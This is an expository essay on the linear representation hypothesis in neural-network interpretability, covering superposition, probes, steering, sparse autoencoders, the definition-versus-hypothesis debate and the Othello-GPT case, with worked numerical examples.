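# Defining features as directions in activation space, and what the definition presupposes

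## What does it mean to call a feature a direction?

In research on how neural networks work internally, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French or a photograph containing a dog's snout. Many researchers hold that networks represent these properties as directions in the space of their internal activations. They call this idea the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), though they disagree about whether it is a hypothesis or a definition. Most later work starts from the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), and the common tools for inspecting and controlling language models rely on it.

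### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights fixed in training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give the standard vocabulary in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Each output coordinate is a neuron, its value on a given input is its activation, and the vector of all activations lies in activation space. A layer with three neurons turns every input into a point in three-dimensional space.

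Models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at one position as a residual stream that runs through the whole model. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Both compute something from the stream and add the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

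That sum follows from the architecture, and its terms are the outputs of layers. Under the LRH, the same vector can also be split into features, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that such a split exists.

A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. When the first vector has length one, the dot product is a projection, which measures how far the second vector extends along the first one's direction. A projection of zero means the two vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal, and a negative projection means the second vector extends in the opposite direction.

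A neuron is a special case of a direction. In a three-neuron layer, the activation of the third neuron is the projection onto (0, 0, 1). The direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) also has length one and blends all three neurons, and it is geometrically just as good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that start out on the two neuron axes of a plane. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so inspecting the neurons one at a time would show only mixtures. The directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost.

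Training has reason to favour the neuron axes only in some parts of the network. Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes those axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In trained transformers, however, the residual stream's axes are still somewhat privileged, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

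### From word analogies to a formula

The idea that directions carry meaning became prominent through word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in a language model's learned word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If that holds in general, adding a single male-to-female vector to any masculine word's vector gives roughly the vector for its feminine partner. The pattern is less general than this example suggests, since GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but below 30% on a larger one.

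Elhage and colleagues extended the idea from word vectors to activations of any kind. Write h for an activation vector, W₁, W₂ and so on for the directions of the features, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the values that those features take on the current input. A representation is linear if

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. Working out from raw text that a passage is in French may take any amount of nonlinear computation. Features might be expected to be stored this way partly because most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. A neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step, because its weights already compute a dot product. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

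### Two features in three dimensions

Suppose that a layer with three neurons represents two features, whether a text is in French and whether it is about law. Let French have the direction a = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and law the direction b = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Both have length one. Their dot product is 2/9 − 4/9 + 2/9 = 0, so they are orthogonal, and neither lines up with a neuron. Now a French contract comes in, with a value of 3 for French and 6 for law. The formula gives

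h = 3a + 6b = (2, 2, 1) + (2, −4, 4) = (4, −2, 5).

Projecting h onto a recovers the exact value for French, (4×2 − 2×2 + 5×1)/3 = 9/3 = 3. Projecting h onto b recovers the exact value for law, (4×1 + 2×2 + 5×2)/3 = 18/3 = 6.

Next, move the law direction to c = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). It still has length one, but its dot product with a is 4/9 − 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees. The same contract now produces

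h = 3a + 6c = (2, 2, 1) + (4, −2, 4) = (6, 0, 5).

Projecting onto a gives 17/3, or about 5.67, for French, whose true value is 3. The excess of 2.67 is the law value times the overlap, 6 × 4/9. The same calculation for law gives 7.33 instead of 6, an excess of 3 × 4/9. This leakage is called interference, and it is most misleading when a feature is absent. An English contract, with French at 0 and law at 6, still scores 2.67 for French, almost as much as a text on another subject with a true French value of 3.

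If every direction has length one, projecting onto Wᵢ gives xᵢ plus an interference term for every other feature j, equal to xⱼ times the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The interference vanishes when the directions are orthogonal or the other features are zero. With two features in three dimensions, we can also avoid it by projecting onto a suitably scaled vector perpendicular to c, the other feature's direction, so the best vector for reading a feature need not be the feature's own direction.

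### Superposition

That remedy no longer works when features outnumber dimensions, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. However, the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which causes interference between them.

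Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Each network compressed a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and was trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Here Wᵀh gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. With 20 features, five dimensions and features that were always active, the network kept the five most important features, gave each its own orthogonal direction and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it stored more than five, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. Sparsity helps because a feature at zero causes no interference, and the ReLU helps because it sets small false readings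 to zero when b is negative.

Sparsity also determines what can be recovered. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A salmon colour with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue lands on (1/3, 0), as does a dark red with one-third red and no green or blue, so no readout can distinguish them. If every colour may use at most two of the three primaries, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour, but this limit excludes salmon because it uses all three.

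Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Superposition would explain this, but polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

### Three ways to find a direction

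In the toy networks, the directions are columns of a matrix, so researchers can read them directly. They don't know the directions in a trained language model in advance, so they estimate them by three main methods.

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activation vectors for texts labeled as French or not French, then fits a vector w, the probe's direction, and a constant so that the dot product of w and an activation vector h, plus the constant, predicts the label. A successful probe shows only that the label can be recovered from the activations, and many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random, untrained weights. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues that limited probes to a few neurons and found single neurons that detect French text. Disabling one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million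 parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A neuron can therefore be a good detector of French and have little effect on what the model does.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector v to the activations at some layer while the model is running, so that h becomes h + v, and checks whether the output shifts towards the concept. A common choice of v is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a finite set of examples may include other factors that happen to occur with the target. In the contract example, if all the French samples were contracts with the values above, and all the English samples had both features at zero, the mean difference under orthogonal directions would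 be 3a + 6b, a "French" vector with twice as much law in it as French. Every later layer also responds nonlinearly to v, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that steering has to be justified by its measured results because the additive architecture does not support it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels. It converts the activation h into a long list of coefficients z = ReLU(Uh + b), then rebuilds the activation as Dz + c, where U, D, b and c are all learned. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many nonzero coefficients. Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is large. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. One direction found in that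 model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its coefficient pushed the model's answers towards the bridge. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so its size is weak evidence of how many features the model has. The method also assumes the formula of Elhage and colleagues, so an SAE will return a sum of directions for any activations, even those of a model that represents some features in another way.

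### What the formula leaves unsaid

One gap in the definition concerns where zero lies. If every feature has the value zero, the formula puts the activation vector at the origin. Methods used in practice do not assume this. The SAE learns a constant c to add to its reconstruction, and in some dictionaries built from averages, every feature is measured from the overall mean activation. The choice of zero affects which features count as present on a given input and which count as negative.

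The formula does not fix the length of Wᵢ either, because doubling Wᵢ and halving xᵢ leaves h unchanged. SAE training usually removes this ambiguity by holding the columns of D at length one, but that does not determine what the values mean. A value of 6 instead of 3 for the French feature might mean that the text has more French words, or that there is stronger evidence that it is French at all. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes presence-coding features from value-coding ones, which represent a quantity such as a coordinate, and suggests that value-coding features may not follow the rules of addition and scaling that the formula relies on.

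The formula also gives each feature a single number. Days of the week don't fit this well, because Engels and colleagues found them arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as a "geometric structure" in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it, and a direction is only one such structure.

The formula describes how feature values go into an activation vector but doesn't specify how to recover them, so using projection in the contract example was a choice. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which activations are sums of this kind, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each value, and points out that the first does not imply the second. A probe that a researcher fits afterwards may also differ from a later layer of the same network,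 and either may recover values that the other never uses.

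## Is "features are directions" a definition or a hypothesis?

The formula for a linear representation starts from a list of features but gives no rule for what belongs on it. Elhage and colleagues write that representing features as directions "isn't a trivial claim", because it isn't obvious what structure a network's activations should have. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. One could therefore object that researchers who choose the features after seeing the activations may always be able to pick ones that are represented linearly.

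### The circularity argument

If "feature" just means a direction in activation space, then "networks represent features as directions" amounts to "networks represent directions as directions", and no experiment can contradict it. Any activation vector can also be written as a weighted sum of directions, even in an untrained network. For example, the activation vector of the French contract, (4, −2, 5), equals 4 times the first neuron's axis, minus 2 times the second, plus 5 times the third.

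If "feature" means something a researcher can identify without looking at directions, such as whether a text is in French, then the claim that features are directions can be false. The researcher first has people label the texts, then searches for a direction where the projection of the activations onto it tracks the labels, and may not find one.

A researcher who finds no direction for French might conclude that the network doesn't represent French linearly, which counts against the hypothesis. Or they might conclude that French was the wrong category and that the network tracks something nearby that does have a direction, perhaps the presence of common French function words. The second conclusion may well be correct. But if the only reason for calling the new category the network's real feature is that it has a direction, the researcher is again defining features as directions, and the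 hypothesis could not have failed. It is an empirical claim only to the extent that something other than linearity determines which features count.

Elhage and colleagues nearly concede the point. They show that a network with several layers can build a nonlinear representation and retrieve information from it, then add that even such cases can be seen as linear representations "with more exotic features".

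### Stipulation, claim and working assumption

Researchers use the sentence "features are directions" in three ways, sometimes within a single paragraph. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, introduces the linear representation hypothesis with "Features are directions in activation space", which reads as a definition. The next sentence makes an empirical claim, that networks "frequently" represent high-level features as directions. "Frequently" would make no sense if features were directions by definition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes features as "input-differentiating directions in latent space". However, a footnote allows other ways of representing a feature as long as intensity scales linearly, including ones in which meaning changes with angle.

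As an empirical claim, the hypothesis can be stronger or weaker. Barez and colleagues describe a strong version in which linear features are the best representation of every concept. Defending that version would require comparing directions with the alternatives. They think the evidence from probes, steering and sparse autoencoders supports only a weaker version, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

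Third, the hypothesis can serve as a working assumption behind a method. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that sparse autoencoders and linear probes both rely on it. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) observes. A method can be useful even when its assumption is only roughly true, so its successes are only weak evidence for the assumption.

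Lee and colleagues found 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". The earliest is a 1976 psychology paper about mental number lines. They sorted a selection of the machine learning papers into eight types of use. The table shows the number of papers they list under each type, and some papers appear under more than one.

| How the paper uses the LRH | Papers listed |
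|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis that supports it | 4 |
| Experiments with supporting examples | 11 |
| Experiments with counterexamples | 6 |
| Analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Statistical test | 2 |
| Critical discussion of its limits | 7 |
| Assumption behind a theoretical result | 5 |
| Assumption that justifies a method | 38 |

The working assumption is by far the most common use in this selection, though the proportions are only suggestive because the selection isn't a random sample. The table has no separate row for stipulation. Lee and colleagues also work out what would follow if the hypothesis failed for some model, layer and feature. Theoretical results that assume the hypothesis would no longer apply there. Observations in papers that use it to justify a method would still stand, but those papers would lose their reason for preferring linear tools, and a nonlinear tool might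 have found more.

### Smith's weak and strong forms

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, tried to remove the ambiguity by using two words. Smith, who was working on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls a direction an "atom" and keeps "feature" for a property of the input or some other variable in the network's computation. The hypothesis then comes in two forms:

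- Weak: networks represent some or many of the features they use as atoms.
- Strong: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as atoms.

He considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear representations is little evidence about what researchers have not yet found. The strength of the weak form also depends on what counts as representing a feature as a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible requirements. The mildest is that the feature correlates with the projection onto the direction, and under that requirement a few correlations are enough to establish the weak form.

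Smith distinguishes both forms from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each atom has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. For example, a network might repeat an internal procedure and count the repetitions along one direction. The count would fit the strong form, but it would match no property of the input or output, and nobody could interpret it without understanding the procedure. The strong form must be combined with monosemanticity to imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

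He also doubts that a longer list of features is a better one. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six atoms, a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle". With enough capacity, it could learn one for every data point.

Smith's main argument against the strong form draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might have an explicit mental picture of the board, but something still has to choose a move from that picture. If this step always required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end. At some point the player must simply be disposed to act in certain ways, and a set of circuits could move knights correctly without containing a "knights move like this" feature anywhere. One of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing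 program that combines a neural network with a tree search. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, its reasons may not be explicitly represented anywhere in the system.

The AlphaZero example shows that a system can have tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. A defender of the strong form could also reply that a tacit rule isn't a feature the network represents, so the claim about all features never covered it. That reply saves the strong form by narrowing the meaning of "feature", which exposes it to the circularity argument.

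In the comments on the essay, one reader doubted that existing experiments could tell whether the strong form is false or is true but with features people can't interpret. Smith answered that the two are distinguishable in principle, because a structure that clearly does a job in the network's algorithm, but that researchers can't describe in terms of individual directions, would count against the strong form. Another reader asked whether MLPs, which are nonlinear by construction, already fit that description. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. He traced the opposite view to work on toy models by Elhage and colleagues, which raised the possibility that MLPs work by manipulating linear subspaces while everything else behaves like noise. A third commenter gave as a reason to expect directions that a network making a yes-or-no decision has a single direction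 perpendicular to its decision boundary, but this holds only if the boundary is flat. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He was most confident that versions including monosemanticity are wrong. He found the version about directions alone easier to defend, though he remained sceptical of it.

### What survives the stipulation

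Smith's answer to the first reader also shows what remains to test if someone insists that features are directions by definition. He used "feature" to mean a direction with a specific function in the model. With that definition, calling directions features is harmless, and the empirical claim is that a model's mechanisms can be usefully described as operations on its directions.

That claim can fail in several ways. The part of the activations that a dictionary of directions leaves out might not be noise. A researcher can test this by deleting that part and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes a lot. The same direction might also have unrelated functions in different contexts, in which case a list of directions with one meaning each would misdescribe the model. Smith reports a mild case of this in small language models. Several dictionary directions seemed to track whether a noun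 was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but looked more specialised on the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset.

A description in terms of directions also has to be simpler than the network it describes, since the neuron axes already provide a complete description. None of these tests depends on whether the directions match human concepts such as French, but the researcher must say beforehand how large a remainder, or how long a description, would count as failure.

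### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that most papers rely on the weak form and that nobody can refute it, because whenever an experiment turns up a feature without a direction, a defender can answer that it "wasn't one of the *some* features". The defender doesn't need to redefine anything, since "some features are linear" is compatible with any number of counterexamples and a single good example makes it true. Redefinition matters for the strong form, whose defender has to show that the counterexample was not a feature or that it consists of linear features. For example, in response to the claim that circles of months refute the hypothesis, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that such circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional linear features.

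The survey's strong form is also stricter than Smith's. Lee and colleagues leave out "or the vast majority", so refuting their version takes only one counterexample, such as the position code that Csordás and colleagues found in a GRU, a type of recurrent network. A few such cases wouldn't refute Smith's version, but "the vast majority" has no definite meaning without a way to count features, and he doesn't offer one.

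Their own proposal is to make the claim about one feature at a time. Even features with the same name can differ. One study of "gender" tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses, so support for one says little about the other. A claim in their format must therefore specify:

- a model M;
- a location l in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 4;
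- a feature specification, consisting of the possible values, a function y(x) that gives the correct value for each input x, a loss that scores wrong predictions, and a tolerance ε;
- a distribution D of inputs.

Write h(x) for the activation vector at l. The model linearly represents the feature if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over x from D of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

For French, y(x) could be 1 for French texts and 0 for others, and the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A tolerance of 0.05 then requires at least 95% accuracy.

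This condition concerns the step from input to activation, which Lee and colleagues call representation formation. Representation use is the step from activation to output. A model uses the representation if a specified intervention on h(x), such as adding the French direction, changes the output as a change in the feature should. Probes provide evidence of formation but not of use.

Specifying the location matters because some linear representations at the last layer follow from the architecture. There the model scores each next word with a dot product between h(x) and a stored vector u for that word, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is therefore h(x) · (u_queen − u_king), so that feature has a direction in every model of this design, trained or not. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical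 arguments for linear representations apply only to this layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle of the network.

The definition still leaves the researcher free to choose ε and the set of inputs. A lenient ε lets poor probes pass, and a small set of inputs can make the test trivial. In d dimensions, a linear probe can match any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 points if the points are in general position (roughly, they don't line up by coincidence). With seven inputs and thousands of dimensions, even random labels would normally count as linearly represented.

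Each claim now covers one feature, so a general claim about networks would need a fair sample of features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested 950 concepts in a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. Shukla reasoned that if steering vectors encode concepts, then decomposing a concept's vector with a sparse autoencoder should recover the dictionary features for that concept more often than chance. Across four steering methods and five layers, the recovery rate among the top 20 features never exceeded 0.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. The prediction failed, but it also depended on the steering vectors, the dictionary and the matching of features to concepts, and any of these could be at fault. The concepts might still have directions of some other kind.

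### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the hypothesis began with an apparent counterexample. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far. They trained it on games of random legal moves and gave it no description of the board or the rules.

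To find out whether the model nevertheless tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4%. Nonlinear probes with one hidden ReLU layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, as *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts. When Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probes to edit the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network seemed to use a nonlinear representation of the board.

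*Actually Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World* (Nanda, 2023) offers a different explanation. One neuron responded to white on square D1 together with black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. The model predicts moves for both players, so Nanda tried labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) systematically compares the two sets of labels. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached between 62% and 75% accuracy, depending on the layer, compared with 61.8% from guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" started at 90.9% and reached 99% by layer 4. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies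 for separately trained probes, rising from 90.8% to 99.5%.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then c = m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose that the network stores m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes

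w₁m + w₂t + b,

and this score has to be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when m and t are both +1 or both −1. Adding the scores for those two cases gives 2b, which must be positive. The disc is white when m and t differ, and adding the scores for those two cases also gives 2b, which must now be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A single ReLU layer can, because

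ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

equals +1 for black and −1 for white. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned a combination of this kind.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They took 1,000 positions, chose a disc to flip in each, and added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. They counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed on the edited board. The average was 2.72 errors without intervention, 0.12 with the nonlinear editing method of Li and colleagues, and 0.10 with the added vector. In the terms of Lee and colleagues, the model both forms and uses a linear representation of "mine" and "yours". With a tolerance of 0.05, this claim passes at the same layer where the black-and-white version fails, though both would pass with a tolerance of 0.3.

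### Vindication or rescue?

Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes Chris Olah, the senior author of the toy models paper, saw the result as a vindication. Its *Circuits Updates* (2023) called it perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis "from a Popperian perspective", a reference to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis must risk being refuted. A prediction based on the hypothesis had gone against the existing evidence and turned out to be correct. The outcome was in doubt beforehand. According to Nanda, Olah had predicted on record that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, expected a truly nonlinear one.

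The prediction was less risky than this suggests because, as Nanda describes it, it didn't specify which features would be linear. If "mine" and "yours" had also failed, a supporter could have kept trying other labels. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with an example about gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network computing gravity has a neuron whose value is 9 when the distance is 3 and 16 when it is 4. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They write that which feature is the natural one "may be in the eye of the beholder".

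In Othello, however, evidence other than the probes supported the choice of labels. The rules are the same for both players, so working out a legal move requires knowing whose disc is whose, but not what colour it is. The neuron that gave Nanda the idea switched colours with each turn, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Once we know whose turn it is, colour and ownership contain the same information. But if the network had stored colour and turn, colour would have been linear and ownership nonlinear, because m = c × t. Relabelling can't change which of the two has a direction, because that depends on how this network works.

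A successful intervention on a single board fits both the colour and ownership descriptions, because at any given moment, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or back. The same direction works across turns, which favours ownership. When Nanda trained separate colour probes for black's moves and white's moves, their directions were nearly opposite.

The result supports a specific claim about ownership in one small model, and the general practice of looking for simpler linear features when a nonlinear probe succeeds. It is much weaker evidence that networks represent everything this way. Nanda called it moderate evidence and cautioned that Othello is far simpler than language. Even Othello-GPT isn't fully explained by its board directions. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified all the legal moves before the layer where probes could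 read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Those shortcuts might have their own directions or be closer to Smith's tacit knowledge.

### Changing the definition along the way

Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature without committing to one, though they have in mind a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They think it would be a mistake to become attached to a definition too early, and cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research improves its definitions as it proceeds. In 2023, Anthropic said more bluntly that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", and suggested that this kind of uncertainty can be productive.

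This is a reasonable defence of the research. In the Othello case, replacing "black" with "mine" improved the description of the network, and a rule against changing the feature after a failed probe would have prevented that. The change was justified because it led to correct predictions about more than the probe's accuracy, such as the effect of adding a vector. A new label supported only by a linear probe's success would not have this justification.

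Anthropic also sketched a definition that would leave less to human judgment, in which features are the simplest factorisation of a model's activations. If A is a table of activations, researchers look for a dictionary D of directions and a table S of sparse coefficients such that A is approximately SD, then add up the information needed to describe S and D. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it can make the coefficients sparser, so that they take less. In tests on synthetic data with a known number of features, the trade-off between information and reconstruction error showed a kink when the dictionary had the correct number of entries. Anthropic's researchers thought that finding such kinks in real activations would be significant evidence for "real features". They could then have used the definition to predict how many features there are, but not to test whether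 features are directions, because writing A as SD already assumes that they are.

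## What does "linear" require beyond a direction?

Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a network linearly represents a feature if a linear probe can recover it. The formula of Elhage and colleagues asks for more, because it also says how the vectors of different features combine. In July 2024 Chris Olah, writing in an Anthropic research update, acknowledged that the original wording had run together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, so that a single number gives the value of each. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah broke down into two properties:

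- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature becomes more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

Olah reserved the term "linear representation" for these two properties, regardless of how many dimensions a feature has. He thought they mattered more than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

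He also considered requiring features to be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function of the activation vector recovers each feature's intensity up to some noise. For one-dimensional features with well-separated directions, this requirement already follows from addition and scaling. For other features it might not. He was unsure how to formalise the requirement or whether it belonged in the definition.

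### Four small codes

A representation can satisfy addition and scaling without giving each feature a single direction. Suppose a network represents wind as a vector. A wind of speed 5 towards the east is (5, 0, 0), the same wind at speed 10 is (10, 0, 0), and a wind of speed 5 towards the north is (0, 5, 0). Temperature adds a number on the third axis. This code satisfies both addition and scaling, but wind has no single direction in activation space unless we split it into an eastward and a northward feature. Each compass bearing has its own ray, so a probe or steering vector for "east wind" would work normally. Olah likewise argues that the existing evidence from probes and steering supports mathematical linearity, whether or not features are one-dimensional.

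Now suppose light rain is (1, 0, 0) and heavy rain, which is twice as intense, is (0, 1, 0), with thunder adding (0, 0, 1) to either. Rain and thunder combine by addition, but doubling the intensity doesn't double the vector. Doubling the vector for light rain gives (2, 0, 0), which the network never produces. A linear probe wouldn't reveal this problem, because the dot product with (1, 2, 0) gives the correct intensity, 1 for light rain and 2 for heavy rain. If a researcher adds another (1, 0, 0) to the vector for light rain, the probe's output rises to 2, the value for heavy rain, but a later neuron that detects heavy rain from the second coordinate doesn't respond.

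Addition can fail even when scaling and readability hold. Let x be the value for French and y the value for law, and let the activation vector be (x, y, min(x, y)). A French text on another subject, with x = 3, gives (3, 0, 0), and an English contract with y = 6 gives (0, 6, 0). A French contract with both values gives (3, 6, 3), not the sum (3, 6, 0). We can still read both values exactly from the first two coordinates, and each feature scales correctly when it appears alone. But law adds (0, 6, 0) to an English text and (0, 6, 3) to a French one. The cosine similarity of those vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length one) is about 0.89, while vectors pointing the same way would have a similarity of 1. We could restore the sum by calling the third coordinate a separate feature, "French legal text", but that would be the circular move again unless we had evidence that the network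 uses it as one.

The three colours in a plane, 120 degrees apart, satisfy addition and scaling but not readability. Their unit vectors sum to zero, so for any readout vector w, the scores for pure red, pure green and pure blue also sum to zero. A readout for red should give 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. The closest linear readout gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, an error of one third on every colour. If only one colour is present at a time, a nonlinear readout can identify it without error from which of the three rays the point lies on.

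### Readable features without a shared direction

Failures of addition like the one in the French contract also occur in trained networks. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three notions of linearity. Linear separability requires that a linear classifier can separate a concept's values. Directional linearity requires that changing the value always moves the activation vector along the same line, though the distance can vary. Additive linearity requires that the same change in value always produces the same displacement.

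Researchers tested directional linearity in 46 image models. For the change from two to three, they used pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of picture, they paired images of "two" with similar images of "three" and averaged the differences between their activation vectors. They then measured how closely that average aligned with the difference for each pair, both in the same kind of picture and in the others.

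Within each kind of picture, every model had a direction for the change that beat a random baseline. Between kinds, only 46.9% of comparisons beat it. In one supervised model, trained on labelled images, cosine similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind, while even the cross-kind similarities that beat the baseline were at most 0.05. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reached 0.65 to 0.86 within a kind and 0.17 to 0.54 across kinds. Some of the variation comes from how the pictures were paired, since two photographs of hands differ in more than the number of fingers. But the same noise affects comparisons within a kind, so it can't easily explain the drop between kinds, which suggests that the supervised model has several directions for "three", depending on the kind of picture.

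Separability also comes in different strengths, which affect what a network can compute next. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a feature weakly linear if some projection gives every input that has the feature a higher score than every input that lacks it. A feature is ε-linear if a linear readout gives its value with small error on every input. If two features each score 0 when absent and anywhere from 1 to 10 when present, a neuron that adds the scores can get 2 when both are present and 10 when only one is. It therefore can't reliably detect "both", and no other choice of weights and threshold would help. If the scores are instead always within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the sum is at least 1.8 when both features are present and at most 1.2 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 works. With ε-linear features, one MLP layer can compute "both" or "either" and output the result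 as an ε-linear feature that later layers can use.

### What linear readability costs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, work out how many dimensions d a layer needs for a decoder to recover the values of all its features. They assume that the sum formula holds for m features and that at most k of the values are nonzero for any text. O(·) means "at most a constant times", and Ω(·) means "at least a constant times". In the linear bounds, the constants depend on the permitted error ε.

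| Decoder | Dimensions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | O(k log(m/k)) are enough | exact |
| Linear | O(k² log m) are enough | error below ε |
| Linear | Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) are necessary | error below ε |

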